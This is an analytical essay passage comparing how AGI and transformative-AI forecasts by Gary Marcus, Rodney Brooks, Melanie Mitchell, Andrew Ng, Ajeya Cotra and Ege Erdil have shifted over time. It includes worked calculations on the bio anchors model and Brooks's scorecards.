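The most common complaint about Marcus is that he predicts no AGI this year, then says the same the next year, while AI learns to do things he doubted it could. The table does list "not in 2025" followed by "not in 2026 (or 7)". Marcus accuses Musk of the same thing, writing that Musk had "quietly" pushed back the date. Musk said in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025, and in August 2026 that it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.

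When 2025 ended without AGI, Musk's forecast was wrong and Marcus's was right. But yearly lower bounds are too easy to get right. By his own count, sixteen of Marcus's seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 were correct, but at least some of them, like the one about AGI, said that something would not happen within twelve months. These results show that he judged the year better than Musk did, but not whether AGI is five or fifty years away.

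Marcus's longer bound moved by at most one year between May 2022 and June 2026. In May 2022 he said that AI would not pass his tests in 2029, in June 2024 he repeated 2029, and in June 2026 he said "this decade", which ends in 2029 or 2030 depending on how one counts. His yearly predictions all follow from that bound, since ruling out AGI through 2029 also rules it out for 2025, 2026 and 2027. If the Bug Bash summary is accurate, he now rules out a further five or six years.

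An unchanged bound doesn't prove good judgment, because the evidence changed a great deal in those four years. In 2022 Marcus wrote that AI had no stable solutions for reasoning, language or common sense, and that the situation had scarcely changed in about five years. Since then LLMs have gone from writing short snippets of code to doing much of the work of professional programmers, and one model's reasoning has impressed Donald Knuth. Someone who thought in 2022 that seven years "might well not be enough" could reasonably have become less sure after seeing this. Marcus seems to have become more sure, since his wording changed from "might well not" to "won't", and he says the progress vindicates his own method. That explanation ought to make AGI seem closer to him, since he always said that the wrong method was holding the field back. At the turn of 2026 he came close to saying so, writing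 that his predictions might be less accurate that year because the field had become more open to new ideas, but he didn't name an earlier date.

None of Marcus's dated bounds on AGI has failed so far. The Brundage bet ends in December 2027, but his main prediction depends on whether a single system can pass three of the five Musk tests in 2029. If one can, he will have been wrong by the terms he wrote in 2022, even if the system falls well short of the definition he adopted in 2026.

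## Rodney Brooks, Melanie Mitchell and Andrew Ng: estimates of decades and longer

Marcus's firmest bound on AGI is around 2030. The roboticist Rodney Brooks put AGI at 2200 and within months wished he had said 2300. The computer scientists Melanie Mitchell and Andrew Ng have been less exact, mostly saying that it is far off or decades away.

### Brooks's predictions of January 2018

Brooks directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. On 1 January 2018, he published on his blog dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel. He thought there was too much hype in all three fields, and he wanted to name years that people could hold him to. He promised to score the predictions every New Year's Day until 2050, just after his 95th birthday.

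He used three labels:

- NET ("no earlier than") means that the event will not happen before the year given.
- BY means that it will have happened by that year.
- NIML ("not in my lifetime") means that it will not happen before 2050.

A NET date is a lower bound, so it stays correct even if the event never happens. A BY date is wrong if the event happens later. Some entries have both, giving a window. The table shows the AI entries most relevant to general intelligence and their status in mid-2026.

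| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's verdict by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Correct (LLMs, in 2023) |
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and doesn't fall into obvious patterns | Lab demo NET 2023, deployed 2025 | Too optimistic |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab demo NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 | No lab demo yet |
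| An AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Open |
| A robot that understands its own existence, or that of humans, as a six-year-old understands humans | NIML | Open |

The last three entries come closest to a date for AGI. Like LeCun's stages, they put animals before people, but Brooks attached years to them. The mouse entry is the vaguest. In 2018 he wrote beside it that he would need a new blog post to explain it, and the note was still there in January 2026.

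Brooks based his dates on how much of a technology already exists. In his view, a technology may arrive fairly soon if it is already in wide use and mostly needs gradual improvement. It is a long way off if only prototypes exist, and "a long, long way off" if nobody has even shown it in a lab. He put human-level intelligence in this last group. He estimated that the field was less than 1% of the way there and had no real ideas about how to reach 5%, but admitted that he had made up both percentages.

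He also expected adoption to be slow. His example was IPv6, a new internet addressing system that engineers defined in 1996, for which his own rules of thumb would have been far too optimistic. By those rules it should have been universal by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 it carried 2% to 20% of traffic, depending on the category.

This is a sensible way to forecast flying cars, which need factories, pilots and regulators, but it is less reliable for software that people can open in a browser. Forecasting from his examples would have ruled out the kind of speed at which ChatGPT spread. But his AGI dates depend mainly on how long AGI takes to invent, and the history of IPv6 gives little evidence about that either way.

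### From 2200 to 2300

Brooks gave his only estimate for AGI itself to Martin Ford for *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews published in 2018. Ford asked researchers for the year by which there would be at least a 50% chance of AGI, so the answers are medians, not lower bounds. Only two of the 18 respondents went on the record. According to the survey chapter on the site of Packt, the book's publisher, they gave the earliest and latest answers, with Ray Kurzweil choosing 2029 and Brooks 2200.

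Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) presented the two together and reported that Brooks expected machines to be only as smart as a mouse by 2029. His own list ruled out a mouse-level system before 2030 and gave no year for its arrival, so the report made him sound slightly more optimistic than he was.

In May 2019 Brooks wrote that he wished he had told Ford 2300, and that this was the year he had been using in recent talks.

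real shift = 2300 − 2200 = +100 years

Brooks gave 2200 as his date one year and 2300 the next. This counts as a real shift because he acknowledged the change and was answering the same question, and it is the only shift so far to a later date. It deserves little weight, though, because both years are round numbers and he probably just meant "centuries".

Brooks, in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, says that in surveys like this he usually predicts that human-level AI will take ten or twenty times longer than the second most pessimistic person does. That isn't true of Ford's survey. Brooks reports that the average of the 18 answers was 2099, which lets us work out the average of the other 17:

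(18 × 2099 − 2200) ÷ 17 ≈ 2093

The second-latest answer must have been 2093 or later, which was at least 75 years away in 2018. Brooks's answer was 182 years away, less than two and a half times as long. He was the most pessimistic respondent, but by much less than he suggests.

### The scorecards from 2021 to 2026

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) found no big milestones in AI in 2020, the year GPT-3 came out. He agreed with the AI researcher Will Bridewell that GPT-3 was like a ouija board, because people saw in it what they wanted to see. He told its admirers that it was "a mirage" and said that its random rants would keep it out of any serious product. He was wrong about this within six months, when GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant based on a descendant of GPT-3, appeared in June 2021. ChatGPT followed in November 2022. Brooks had made the remark in his commentary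 rather than in the table, so he never counted it in a scorecard.

Brooks's 2021 scorecard includes the first entry he said was too pessimistic. In 2018 he had predicted that venture capitalists would not realize before 2021 that a start-up needed more than "X + Deep Learning" to pay off. Many realized it sooner, and he said he had written the prediction out of frustration, which was "stupid of me". Two years later, it was still the only entry marked as too pessimistic.

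#### After ChatGPT

About a month after ChatGPT's launch, Brooks (2023) wrote "Calm down people" in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*. He thought that neither super powerful AI nor the end of the world was near. His main argument was that people confuse performance with competence. Someone who can discuss an X-ray image can surely also look out of the window and describe the weather, so we assume that a machine that does the first can do the second. With AI, he said, you can't infer skill at related tasks from skill at one.

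Brooks gave the new systems some credit, writing that their performance "pushes way past" the old comparisons based on the Turing test. But he didn't bring any date forward, and said that things would go even slower overall than he had thought in 2018. He expected neurosymbolic AI to bring short-term progress but not to be a solid foundation for intelligent machines "over the next few centuries". That phrase is consistent with a date of 2200 or 2300, so ChatGPT doesn't seem to have changed his view of how far away AGI is.

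In his January 2024 scorecard, Brooks called ChatGPT and similar systems the "indisputable next big thing". He marked his 2018 prediction that a next big thing would emerge as correct, since it had arrived in the first year of his window. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quoted his warning in the same scorecard that an AI winter (a collapse in interest and funding) might be "just around the corner". Two years later no winter had come, and Brooks was writing about massive investments and the craziest hype he had seen in 50 years.

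Brooks's claim to have foreseen LLMs is weaker than his score suggests. He had predicted something "beyond deep learning", and LLMs are deep learning. In January 2022 he discounted two or three candidates because they came out of the deep learning tradition, and a year later he thought the next big thing might be neurosymbolic AI. By the standard he applied in 2022, the prediction should still be open.

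Some evidence supports his more generous reading. A reader whom Brooks addressed as Yann, and who may well have been LeCun, commented on the original post that deep learning was not going away. Brooks agreed, replying that he expected only the hype bubble to burst and a "new poster child" for AI to replace it. LLMs became that poster child. In 2026 he answered "No and yes" to the question of whether he had seen them coming, because he had predicted that something big would arrive but had no idea what.

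#### What he says he got wrong

In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, part of his January 2025 scorecard, Brooks (2025) listed things the world was "not on the verge of", including the end of coding as a job, replacing scientists with AI programs, and replacing truck drivers worldwide. He gave no dates for these, but he did not expect humanoid robots to take jobs for decades. By late 2025 some programmers had stopped writing code by hand, but they were still programmers, so the claim about coding jobs has not failed.

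Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, wrote that his predictions had held up pretty well but that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. The clearest miss in AI was his prediction about conversational agents. Two years earlier he had said that ChatGPT met half of his description, since it could talk without falling into recognizable patterns. He now said that it still lacked the other half, long-term context. He thought LLMs would need some kind of episodic memory, and probably continuous updating, to have it.

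A different judge might say Brooks was about right. By 2025 ChatGPT could save facts about a user and refer to past conversations, which is arguably what an ordinary reader of the 2018 entry would have expected. By that reading, his main mistake was to expect the agent on a smart speaker first. Brooks wanted more than the entry had specified, an agent that understands "the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations".

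The same scorecard covers a robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door. Brooks wrote that he had "missed calling this last year", meaning that he had forgotten to score it, so the comment is not a second admission of error. His NET dates for it were correct, because no such robot existed. He then became more pessimistic, saying he no longer expected to see one deployed this decade.

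He also wrote that coding assistants had made "real progress", but in a "narrow" field. He thought LLMs produce something that sounds like an answer, whether or not it is accurate, so the main work ahead was constraining them. He made this one of five new predictions for 2026 to 2035. Another was that researchers would explore replacements for today's artificial neurons, a design from around 1960, but that no clear winner would emerge by 2036. He said both predictions were about whether something would happen within those ten years, not when.

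#### The tables in 2026

Brooks (2026) dropped his long yearly tables in mid-2026 with *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He scored seven predictions early because he was sure enough of the outcome, and left 19 open. Seven of those are about AI and robotics, and none is due before 2030. He still expected a robot that seems as intelligent as a dog no earlier than 2048, and still did not expect one that understands humans the way a six-year-old does in his lifetime.

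Brooks made it a rule never to edit his 2018 dates, so any change of mind would appear in the comments beside them. In his January 2026 table, the mouse, dog and six-year-old entries have no comments. His general remarks point toward later dates, though, at a time when Chollet and Hassabis were bringing theirs forward. In 2021 he worried that he had been too optimistic, in 2023 he expected slower progress than before, and in 2026 he said that two of his home-robot dates were "in real danger" because there hadn't even been a lab demonstration.

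One entry did change. Brooks's 2018 list and 2021 scorecard predicted a first restricted driverless taxi service in a major US city no earlier than 2022, but the 2023 scorecard and the mid-2026 tables say no earlier than 2021. This is probably a copying mistake. By his own account, no meaningful service of this kind existed before 2022, so the prediction is correct with either year. Readers can find the change only because he left the original list online.

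#### Who decides

Brooks judges his own predictions, and since January 2025 he has used a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have arrived sooner than he predicted, but not in the form that people had promised. His main example is Waymo's taxis. They have no driver on board, but remote staff sometimes tell them what to do, and gig workers close doors that passengers have left open.

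The distinction is reasonable for taxis, since the staff exist and cost money. It would be much harder to apply to a robot that "seems as intelligent" as a dog, because that entry is about how the robot seems. Someone could sell a convincing robot dog in 2035, and Brooks could say it wasn't what people meant in 2018.

Brooks doesn't always interpret his predictions in his own favor. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. When he scored this prediction in 2026, he decided to count Waymo's service as driverless after all, which made the prediction easier to prove wrong. Waymo had served five major cities in 2025 and planned to serve ten in 2026, so he concluded that it would not get from ten to 50 in one more year.

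### Melanie Mitchell: far away, but no year

In *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019), Mitchell, who works at the Santa Fe Institute, answered the question of how far off general human-level AI was by quoting two other people. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, advised taking your estimate and doubling, tripling and quadrupling it. Andrej Karpathy had written in 2012 that the field was "really, really far away".

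Neither answer can be turned into a date. Taken literally, Etzioni's rule turns an estimate of ten years into 40 years, or 240 if the multiplications are compounded, but he surely meant it as a joke about optimists.

Mitchell's 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* explains why she distrusts early dates. AI has gone through several rounds of excitement and disappointment since the 1950s, and she blames this partly on four common mistakes.

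1. Treating narrow intelligence as a step on a continuous path to general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy. His brother compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress toward landing on the moon.
2. Assuming that what is easy for people is easy for machines, and that what is hard for people is hard for machines. This is Moravec's paradox again.
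3. Using wishful mnemonics, a phrase from the AI researcher Drew McDermott. Researchers name a program or test after the human ability they hope it involves, and then take the name at face value. A program can do well on a test of "reading comprehension" by finding the right phrase in a passage.
4. Assuming that intelligence is all in the brain. If thinking depends on having a body and feelings, a computer as powerful as the brain would not be enough.

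The fourth fallacy matters most for dates, because it casts doubt on any forecast that starts from the brain's computing power, as Cotra's does.

All four are reasons to distrust a confident early date, but they don't support any particular late one, because they would apply equally if AGI were 15 years away or 150. LLMs have made the first and fourth look less certain than they did in 2021. A single network with no body, trained mostly to predict text, can now translate, write software and help with mathematical research. That doesn't prove that narrow systems lead to general ones, but it is much more progress than the monkey comparison suggests.

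#### Her response to better scores

Mitchell usually responds to the models' progress by asking whether the tests measure what they are supposed to. An early example is her discussion of Winograd schemas, sentences in which a pronoun could refer to two things and the reader needs common sense to pick the right one. In *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?*, a December 2021 article for Quanta, she reported that the best program in a 2016 contest had got 58% right and that GPT-3 had since got nearly 90%. She concluded that the sentences had not been a good enough test of understanding.

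She then turned to puzzles modeled on Chollet's. In 2023 Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev gave people and GPT-4 a set of deliberately simple ones, each based on a concept such as "inside" or "above". People got 91% right and GPT-4 got 33%. In 2025, after reasoning models had appeared, Beger, Mitchell and colleagues repeated the test and also asked for the rule behind each answer. Some models matched people's accuracy when they received the puzzles as text. But their rules often relied on surface features of the grids and captured the intended concept much less often than people's rules did.

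This is stronger evidence than a score alone, because a model that gets the right answer for the wrong reason will probably fail when the surface features change. Chollet brought his AGI date forward after reasoning models did well on his puzzles. Mitchell, who had not given a date, responded to similar results by changing her account of what the models could do.

Mitchell's 2024 essay in Science, *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, suggests that she gives no date for AGI because she thinks the term is undefined. It argues that people mean very different things by AGI, and that long-term scientific research, rather than media debates or speculation, will settle its meaning and consequences. Her estimate that AGI is "really, really far away" contains no date, so it can't be classed as moved or unchanged by the test used for the other speakers. The estimate would look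 wrong if AGI arrived in the next few years, but it is unclear how late AGI would have to arrive for it to look right.

### Andrew Ng: "decades"

Ng co-founded Google Brain, an AI research team at Google, and the online education company Coursera. Unlike Marcus, he is skeptical only about AGI, not about deep learning, which he has taught to millions of people.

In his 2019 course *AI for Everyone*, Ng defined AGI as AI that can do anything a human can do, or perhaps more. He said he saw huge progress in AI for single tasks and almost none toward AGI. He thought AGI would require several breakthroughs, which might take decades, or hundreds or even thousands of years.

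By 2024, after GPT-4, Ng was saying that AGI was many decades away, maybe even longer. He now defined it as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, such as learning to drive a car or writing a PhD thesis. He said he hoped to see it in his lifetime but wasn't sure he would. He also said that companies promising AGI within a year or two had set a lower bar for it.

If "decades" means at least 20 years and "many decades" at least 30, the near ends of the two statements are:

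2019 + 20 = 2039

2024 + 30 = 2054

The near end of Ng's range moved later, if anything. The far end seems to have moved closer, since he no longer mentioned thousands of years and thought AGI was possible within his lifetime (he was born in 1976). But he may have just worded the same view differently, and he didn't describe either change as an update. The definition of AGI is similar in both statements, but the range is too loose to show that his date moved, so the entry is "unclear".

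Repeating "decades," like "twenty years," also moves the implied date later each time. Brooks avoids this problem by giving fixed years, such as NET 2048.

Around New Year 2026, Ng turned from dates to tests and proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" in his newsletter, The Batch. A judge would spend several days giving work to a test subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, who would have a computer with internet access and ordinary office software. For example, the judge might train the subject to answer calls for a company and then have it take calls. The AI would pass if it did the work as well as the professional. Unlike most benchmarks, the test has no fixed set of questions that a company could prepare for. Ng thought the test would be useful even if every system failed, because the failures would calm the hype.

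The test is also easier in one way than Ng's 2024 definition, because it doesn't include driving a car. A system might pass the test years before it could do every intellectual task that a person can, so if Ng gives a year for passing, it won't be directly comparable with his "many decades".

### Brooks's years and Ng's "decades" as commitments

If AGI arrived in 2035 and everyone agreed that it had, Brooks's dog and six-year-old entries would almost certainly be wrong, and he has promised to mark them in public. Ng would also be wrong, since 2035 is only 16 years after 2019 and 11 after 2024, but he has not committed to checking his estimates.

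If AGI arrives in 2080, Brooks's entries and Ng's "decades" would both still be correct, while the answer Brooks gave to Ford would be wrong by 120 years. Most of Brooks's entries on general intelligence are lower bounds, which can't show that he was too pessimistic about a distant date. His scoring partly makes up for this by counting some errors of optimism. When the event still hasn't happened years after a NET date, he sometimes marks himself as too optimistic, even though the prediction was technically right.

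Brooks's method is better than Ng's at showing what he believed in 2018, and it has led him to admit several mistakes. In nearly all of them, things arrived later than he expected, which supports his general outlook. His misjudgment of GPT-3 is evidence against that outlook, but it was not scored. His good record on taxis and parcel robots is not evidence that he is right about AGI, because those predictions mostly concerned how fast companies can put machines on streets and in homes, and LLMs improved without needing to be in either place.

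Unlike Brooks's list, Ng's proposed test has a judge who didn't make the prediction. Marcus's bet with Brundage has a panel for the same purpose. Brooks could do the same for his prediction about a mouse-level system, the next of his general-intelligence predictions to fall due. He would need to write down, before 2030, what such a system has to do and who will decide whether one exists.

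## Ajeya Cotra, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil: forecasters who published medians

Brooks's "no earlier than" dates set only a lower bound. Ajeya Cotra, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil have given probabilities for advanced AI arriving by particular years, so readers can work out how far each has moved. Unlike Marcus, they did not object to deep learning. They expected a long wait because of the computing power AI would need or the time it would take to change the economy.

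### Transformative AI

Cotra made her 2020 forecast at Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know when to expect transformative AI (TAI), with an impact like the Industrial Revolution's. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she gave a version that can be measured, in which economic growth becomes ten times faster. The world economy doubles about every 25 years, and with TAI it would double every two and a half:

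growth now: 2^(1/25) − 1 ≈ 3% a year

growth with TAI: 2^(1/2.5) − 1 ≈ 32% a year

Definitions of AGI describe what a system can do, while the definition of transformative AI (TAI) describes its effect on the world. Either could come first. An AI that was excellent at AI research but poor at law or cooking might cause explosive economic growth without being AGI. AGI could also exist for years with little effect on growth if it cost too much to run or governments restricted it. A median date for TAI is therefore not a median date for AGI, though people often quote Cotra's as if it were.

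### The biological anchors model

Cotra's model estimates when someone could afford to train a transformative system. Part of the method, as *Biological anchors* explains, is to work out what the brain does and ask what it would cost to match it. The steps are:

1. Estimate how much computing the brain does. A typical figure is 10¹⁵ operations per second.
2. Estimate how much computing it would take to train a neural network to that level with the methods of 2020. This is very uncertain, so Cotra used several estimates, the "anchors" of the title. Some assume a network about as large as the brain and vary the length of the tasks it practices on, from seconds to years. The most expensive one counts the computing done by the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution. She gave each anchor a weight and combined them.
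3. Lower this requirement every year, because researchers keep finding better algorithms. She assumed that it would halve about every two and a half years.
4. Project how much computing a dollar will buy. She started from 10¹⁷ operations per dollar in 2020 and had the figure double about every two and a half years.
5. Project how much money someone would be willing to spend on one training run.

Training becomes affordable in the first year when

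spending × computing per dollar ≥ computing required

The anchors give a range of requirements, so the model produces a probability for each year. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train, which left a gap of roughly twelve orders of magnitude for the model to cover.

Cotra's model produced the forecast that is usually quoted, with a median of 2052. People who quote it tend to leave out two caveats. The model estimates when training becomes affordable, and somebody would still have to build the system. Cotra also did not try to model outside events, such as wars or regulation, that might stop normal progress.

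Her personal probabilities were close to the model's, at 15% by 2036 and 50% by 2050.

### The update of August 2022

Cotra published new probabilities on 3 August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT came out. She had done most of the work on the original report by July 2020, a month after GPT-3 came out, so neither release falls between the two forecasts.

| | 2020 forecast | 2022 forecast |
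|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | About 2032 | About 2026 |
| 15% chance | 2036 | 2030 |
| Chance by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Median | About 2050 | About 2040 |
| Chance by 2050 | 50% | 60% |
| 60% chance | About 2064 | 2050 |

The median moved ten years earlier in two years. The chance by 2036 changed more than any other entry in relative terms, and Cotra measured the change by comparing odds:

(0.35 ÷ 0.65) ÷ (0.15 ÷ 0.85) ≈ 3

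What Cotra had learned and thought about since 2020 was three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

She listed her reasons for the earlier dates roughly in order of importance:

1. She now had a lower bar in mind. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do almost everything remote workers do, science above all. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most research and engineering in machine learning, because AI could then speed up its own development. If people needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, and AI developers made the field ten times faster, the wait would be one year.
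2. She had thought that TAI would need to pick up new skills about as efficiently as people do, and that training this ability would require practice tasks lasting hours. A system that only had to speed up AI research might manage without it, which makes training much cheaper.
3. She gave explicit weight to the idea that scaling up language models to about the size of the brain would be enough. Her cheapest brain-sized anchor had assumed practice tasks about 32 times as long as a language model needs.
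4. Useful AI products would attract investment in chips and research, and AI might automate part of the research, so progress could run ahead of the old trends.
5. Deep learning had kept improving with scale. She had already given this an 80% chance of leading to TAI, so two more years without a wall changed little.
6. Scores on some benchmarks had risen notably faster than forecasters predicted.
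7. She had set the price of computing in 2020 too high. Three corrections, of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, meant that a dollar bought almost ten times as much as she had assumed.

She also had reasons to expect a longer wait. New research on language models had found that training data should grow in proportion to a model's size, not to its size raised to the power of 0.8. A model 1,000 times larger would therefore need 1,000 times as much data rather than 250 times. This can make AI arrive later in Cotra's model, despite one reader's objection that a more efficient way to train can't do so, because she uses the brain to fix the size of the network.

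Her other reason was that companies had been slow to turn language models into products. She had expected personal assistants that write emails and do simple shopping, and coding tools that excited people more than OpenAI's Codex did at the time. ChatGPT weakened this reason within months.

Cotra wrote that she had changed her forecast mostly by thinking more and talking to people, not in response to events in the world. She saw possible bias in both directions. Large updates would make her old forecast look unreasonable, which gave her a motive to move slowly, but most of her friends already believed in short timelines, which could push her toward earlier dates. For two years people had told her that her dates were too late, and almost nobody had told her they were too early, although most economists and machine-learning researchers probably would have.

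Readers also found it odd that her new numbers put the chance of TAI arriving at 3.75% a year from 2036 to 2040 and then only 1% a year until 2050. Cotra replied that the spending boom could not go on indefinitely, so progress would slow if TAI had not arrived by some point in the 2040s or 2050s.

This is an acknowledged update by the test used for every speaker. Cotra defined TAI by the same effect on the world in both years, gave probabilities both times, and said she had changed her mind. Her first reason was a new view of what an AI would have to do to have that effect.

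### Cotra's dates since 2022

Cotra has kept moving her dates earlier, but for a different milestone each time.

| Date | Milestone | Her median |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | TAI | About 2050 |
| August 2022 | TAI | About 2040 |
| November 2023 | AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs | 13 years away, or 2036 |
| About 2025 | A capability milestone weaker than TAI | 2031 or 2032 |
| 2026 | AI matters more than people to AI research | About 2030, from rough wording |

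Cotra's entry for 2023 comes from a debate with Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo on the forum LessWrong. Her entry for about 2025 comes from a reply to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, in which she gave a milestone easier than TAI a 25% chance of arriving by about 2028. Her original model had given TAI a chance of about 5% by then, and the easier milestone accounts for some of the difference.

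Cotra now works at METR and edits a newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. In January 2026 she rejected the claim that Claude Opus 4.5 was already AGI and argued for clearer milestones (Planned Obsolescence). She later proposed three. AI reaches adequacy in a field when it can make some progress without people, however slowly. It reaches parity when losing the AI would slow the field more than losing the people, and supremacy when human involvement only hinders progress. She expected adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, thought parity could follow a couple of years later, and expected supremacy within a year after that (Planned Obsolescence). This would put parity around 2030 and supremacy around 2031.

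A fully self-sufficient AI, which could keep itself running if everyone died, would take longer because it needs robots, mines and chip factories. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* quotes Cotra as saying this was "more likely than not within 10 years". The journalist Timothy B. Lee, debating her, put his median at 50 years.

In January 2026, Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. She gave a 5% chance that an AI would beat the world's top expert in any field (Planned Obsolescence).

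In the same post, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest software task, measured in human working time, that an AI could complete half the time by December. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she raised her guess to over 100 hours. She kept her 10% estimate, although other forecasters had told her it was too high, and wrote that she no longer saw any solid trend that would rule out automation that year.

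In August 2026, Cotra judged in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Several systems had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but none had come close to organizing a wedding. She wasn't sure that the faster pace should raise her odds for the extreme outcomes, because she had chosen the milestones partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI.

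That caution is reasonable, but in 2022 Cotra moved her median by ten years with hardly any new events to point to.

### One wrong input

In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the model in an Astral Codex Ten post, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thought Cotra had been right about nearly all the difficult parts. AI had improved mainly through more computing power, as she assumed, and she had come close on spending and hardware prices. Yet her median now looked about 20 years too late. He blamed her estimate of algorithmic progress, which was 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%.

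His numbers come from John Crox's 2025 assessment of a later version of the model, which Tom Davidson published in 2023. Crox replaced the assumptions with measurements by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The old assumptions had the computing used to train AI growing 3.6-fold a year, counting better algorithms as extra computing, while the measured growth was 10.7-fold. With the new numbers, Davidson's median moved from 2043 to 2030.

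Cotra had warned readers about this input, writing, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." She relied mainly on one paper by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, halved every 16 months, or progress of about 68% a year. Cotra chose a slower rate because she thought researchers could improve faster on a narrow test they were directly aiming at than on a transformative system that nobody had built. Alexander says the opposite is true, because researchers had already found most of the easy savings on image classification, while frontier AI still had plenty of room to improve.

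A simplified calculation gives an idea of how much this one input matters. Assume a gap of twelve orders of magnitude in 2020 and steady growth:

years to wait = 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)

| Assumptions | Yearly growth | Years to wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old figures for everything | 3.6 times | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Measured growth in computing, old algorithms figure | 4.7 times | 17.9 | 2038 |
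| Measured algorithms figure, old growth in computing | 8.3 times | 13.1 | 2033 |
| Measured figures for both | 10.7 times | 11.7 | 2032 |

The dates are rough, because in Cotra's model growth slows as budgets reach their limits, which is partly why her median was later than 2042. But the calculation supports Alexander. Correcting the algorithms figure alone makes the date nine years earlier, and correcting everything else makes it four years earlier. If Cotra had used Hernandez and Brown's 68%, the date would have been about 2038, so the problem was partly her choice of a slower rate and partly the paper, which was a poor guide.

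Other mistakes mattered much less. The tenfold error in the 2020 price of computing, which she corrected in 2022, shifts the date by less than two years in this calculation. The choice of anchors, which drew a lot of ridicule, also mattered little. According to Alexander, the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the estimates. An error in a growth rate matters more because it compounds every year, while an error in the starting point or the target happens once.

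Critics had noticed the weak input well before 2026. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers. In the comments on the 2022 update, a reader asked Cotra whether she still assumed a doubling every two and a half years, since newer data suggested one year. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety group, wrote that the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs like this one instead of ranges that change over time. His criticism may be the more useful one, because Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as the current median, and a wide range for algorithmic progress would have raised that chance.

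A commenter on the review proposed instead that social pressure had more or less settled the answer in advance, so if Cotra had used the right figure for algorithms, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable. Alexander replied that she had little freedom, because hardly any other studies existed and her other inputs were about right. The commenter pointed out that the 2022 update had shortened her timeline through several changes, none of them a simple increase in the algorithms figure (Astral Codex Ten).

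Cotra took ten years off her median mostly by rethinking what an AI would have to do, which is evidence against the claim that one number explains everything. Her update is weak evidence of social pressure, though. It came before the largest shift in opinion, which came with ChatGPT, and anyone who builds a model with a dozen judgment calls could have made some of them differently.

Alexander calls Cotra's date wrong because most informed people now expect an earlier one, but nobody knows yet whether AGI will arrive around 2030. He also takes comfort that the corrected model agrees with those people. They have seen the same rapid growth in computing and algorithms that went into the correction, so the agreement is partly circular. He has established only that her forecast of the inputs was wrong.

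### Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu

Erdil worked at Epoch AI, whose measurements move the model's date to 2030, but he still expects AGI much later. He disagrees with forecasters who expect it soon about how much useful work the extra computing will produce.

In a November 2023 debate, Erdil gave a median of 40 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. By April 2025 he expected full automation of remote work around 2045.

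2045 − (2023 + 40) = −18 years

The two milestones are nearly the same, and the second is slightly harder if anything, so this is probably a real shift and larger than Cotra's in 2022. Readers could easily miss it, because the 2025 article that set out Erdil's view was called *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. A podcast interview with Patel the same month was titled "AGI is still 30 years away", which implies 2055, but Erdil named 2045 in the interview. Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, told Patel to shorten Erdil's prediction by about five years or 20%, which gives 2040 or 2041.

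Erdil made three main arguments in the article. First, he sees no established trend that leads to AI automating everything within two or three years. Second, he doubts that AI could rapidly improve itself through better software alone. Research requires experiments that run on chips, so a million AI researchers sharing today's data centers would soon have to wait to run theirs. Third, he expects Moravec's paradox to cause trouble once companies use AI agents widely in ordinary jobs.

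He told Patel that past breakthroughs had required enormous increases in computing and that spending cannot grow at this pace for much longer. Cotra had said something similar in 2022, but she gave TAI an even chance of arriving before the slowdown.

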